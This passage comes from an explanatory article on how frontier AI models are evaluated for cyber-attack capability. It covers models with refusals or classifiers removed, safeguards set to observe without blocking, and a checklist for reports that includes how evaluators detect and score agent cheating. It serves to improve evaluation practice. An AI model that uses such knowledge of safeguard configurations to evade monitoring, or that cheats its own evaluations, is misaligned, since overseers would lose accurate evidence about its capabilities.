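An attack by a helpful-only model would be weaker evidence about the released version than the same attack by a model with only its external classifier removed. OpenAI's phrase "reduced cyber refusals" leaves some doubt about which description better fits the Hugging Face models.

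Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by leaving the filters running without letting them block anything. OpenAI set its safeguards to observation only in the decoy test it built after the attack. The model acts as if it had no filters, but evaluators can still see which actions the filters would have stopped, so one set of runs provides evidence about both the model and its protections.

### What a report needs to state

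A reader can interpret a result only if the report gives the conditions that could have changed it. The most important are:

- **Model:** the exact version, the date of the test and any difference in training from the released model.
- **Objective:** what the agent had to achieve, how the evaluators checked it, and whether anyone has shown that it is possible.
- **Scope:** the exact wording of the permissions and limits, including any rules for internet use.
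- **Network:** what the agent could reach, what the evaluators told it about the connection, and how they verified that the connection matched.
- **Safeguards:** the state of each one separately, whether blocking, observing or off.
- **Starting position:** the access, information and tools the agent began with, including any it got by mistake.
- **Opposition:** whether any person or system was trying to detect and stop the attack.
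- **Effort:** the token and time budgets, the scaffold, and any help from people during a run.
- **Runs:** the number started, completed and discarded, and whether one run could affect another.
- **Cheating:** how the evaluators looked for it and how they scored the runs where they found it.
- **Targets:** the age of the software and flaws, and whether solutions were already public.
- **Independence:** who paid for the test, who supplied the model and who could edit the report.

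AISI's Zero Energy report does well on several of these, particularly in disclosing the router mistake even though it weakens the headline result. Irregular's assessment of Astra is less complete. It describes the task suites and discloses that Irregular worked with OpenAI, but it doesn't state which safeguards were on or how many attempts the model had at each FrontierCyber challenge. The number of attempts matters most for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, because solving 86 challenges on the first try would be more impressive than solving 86 at least once in ten attempts.
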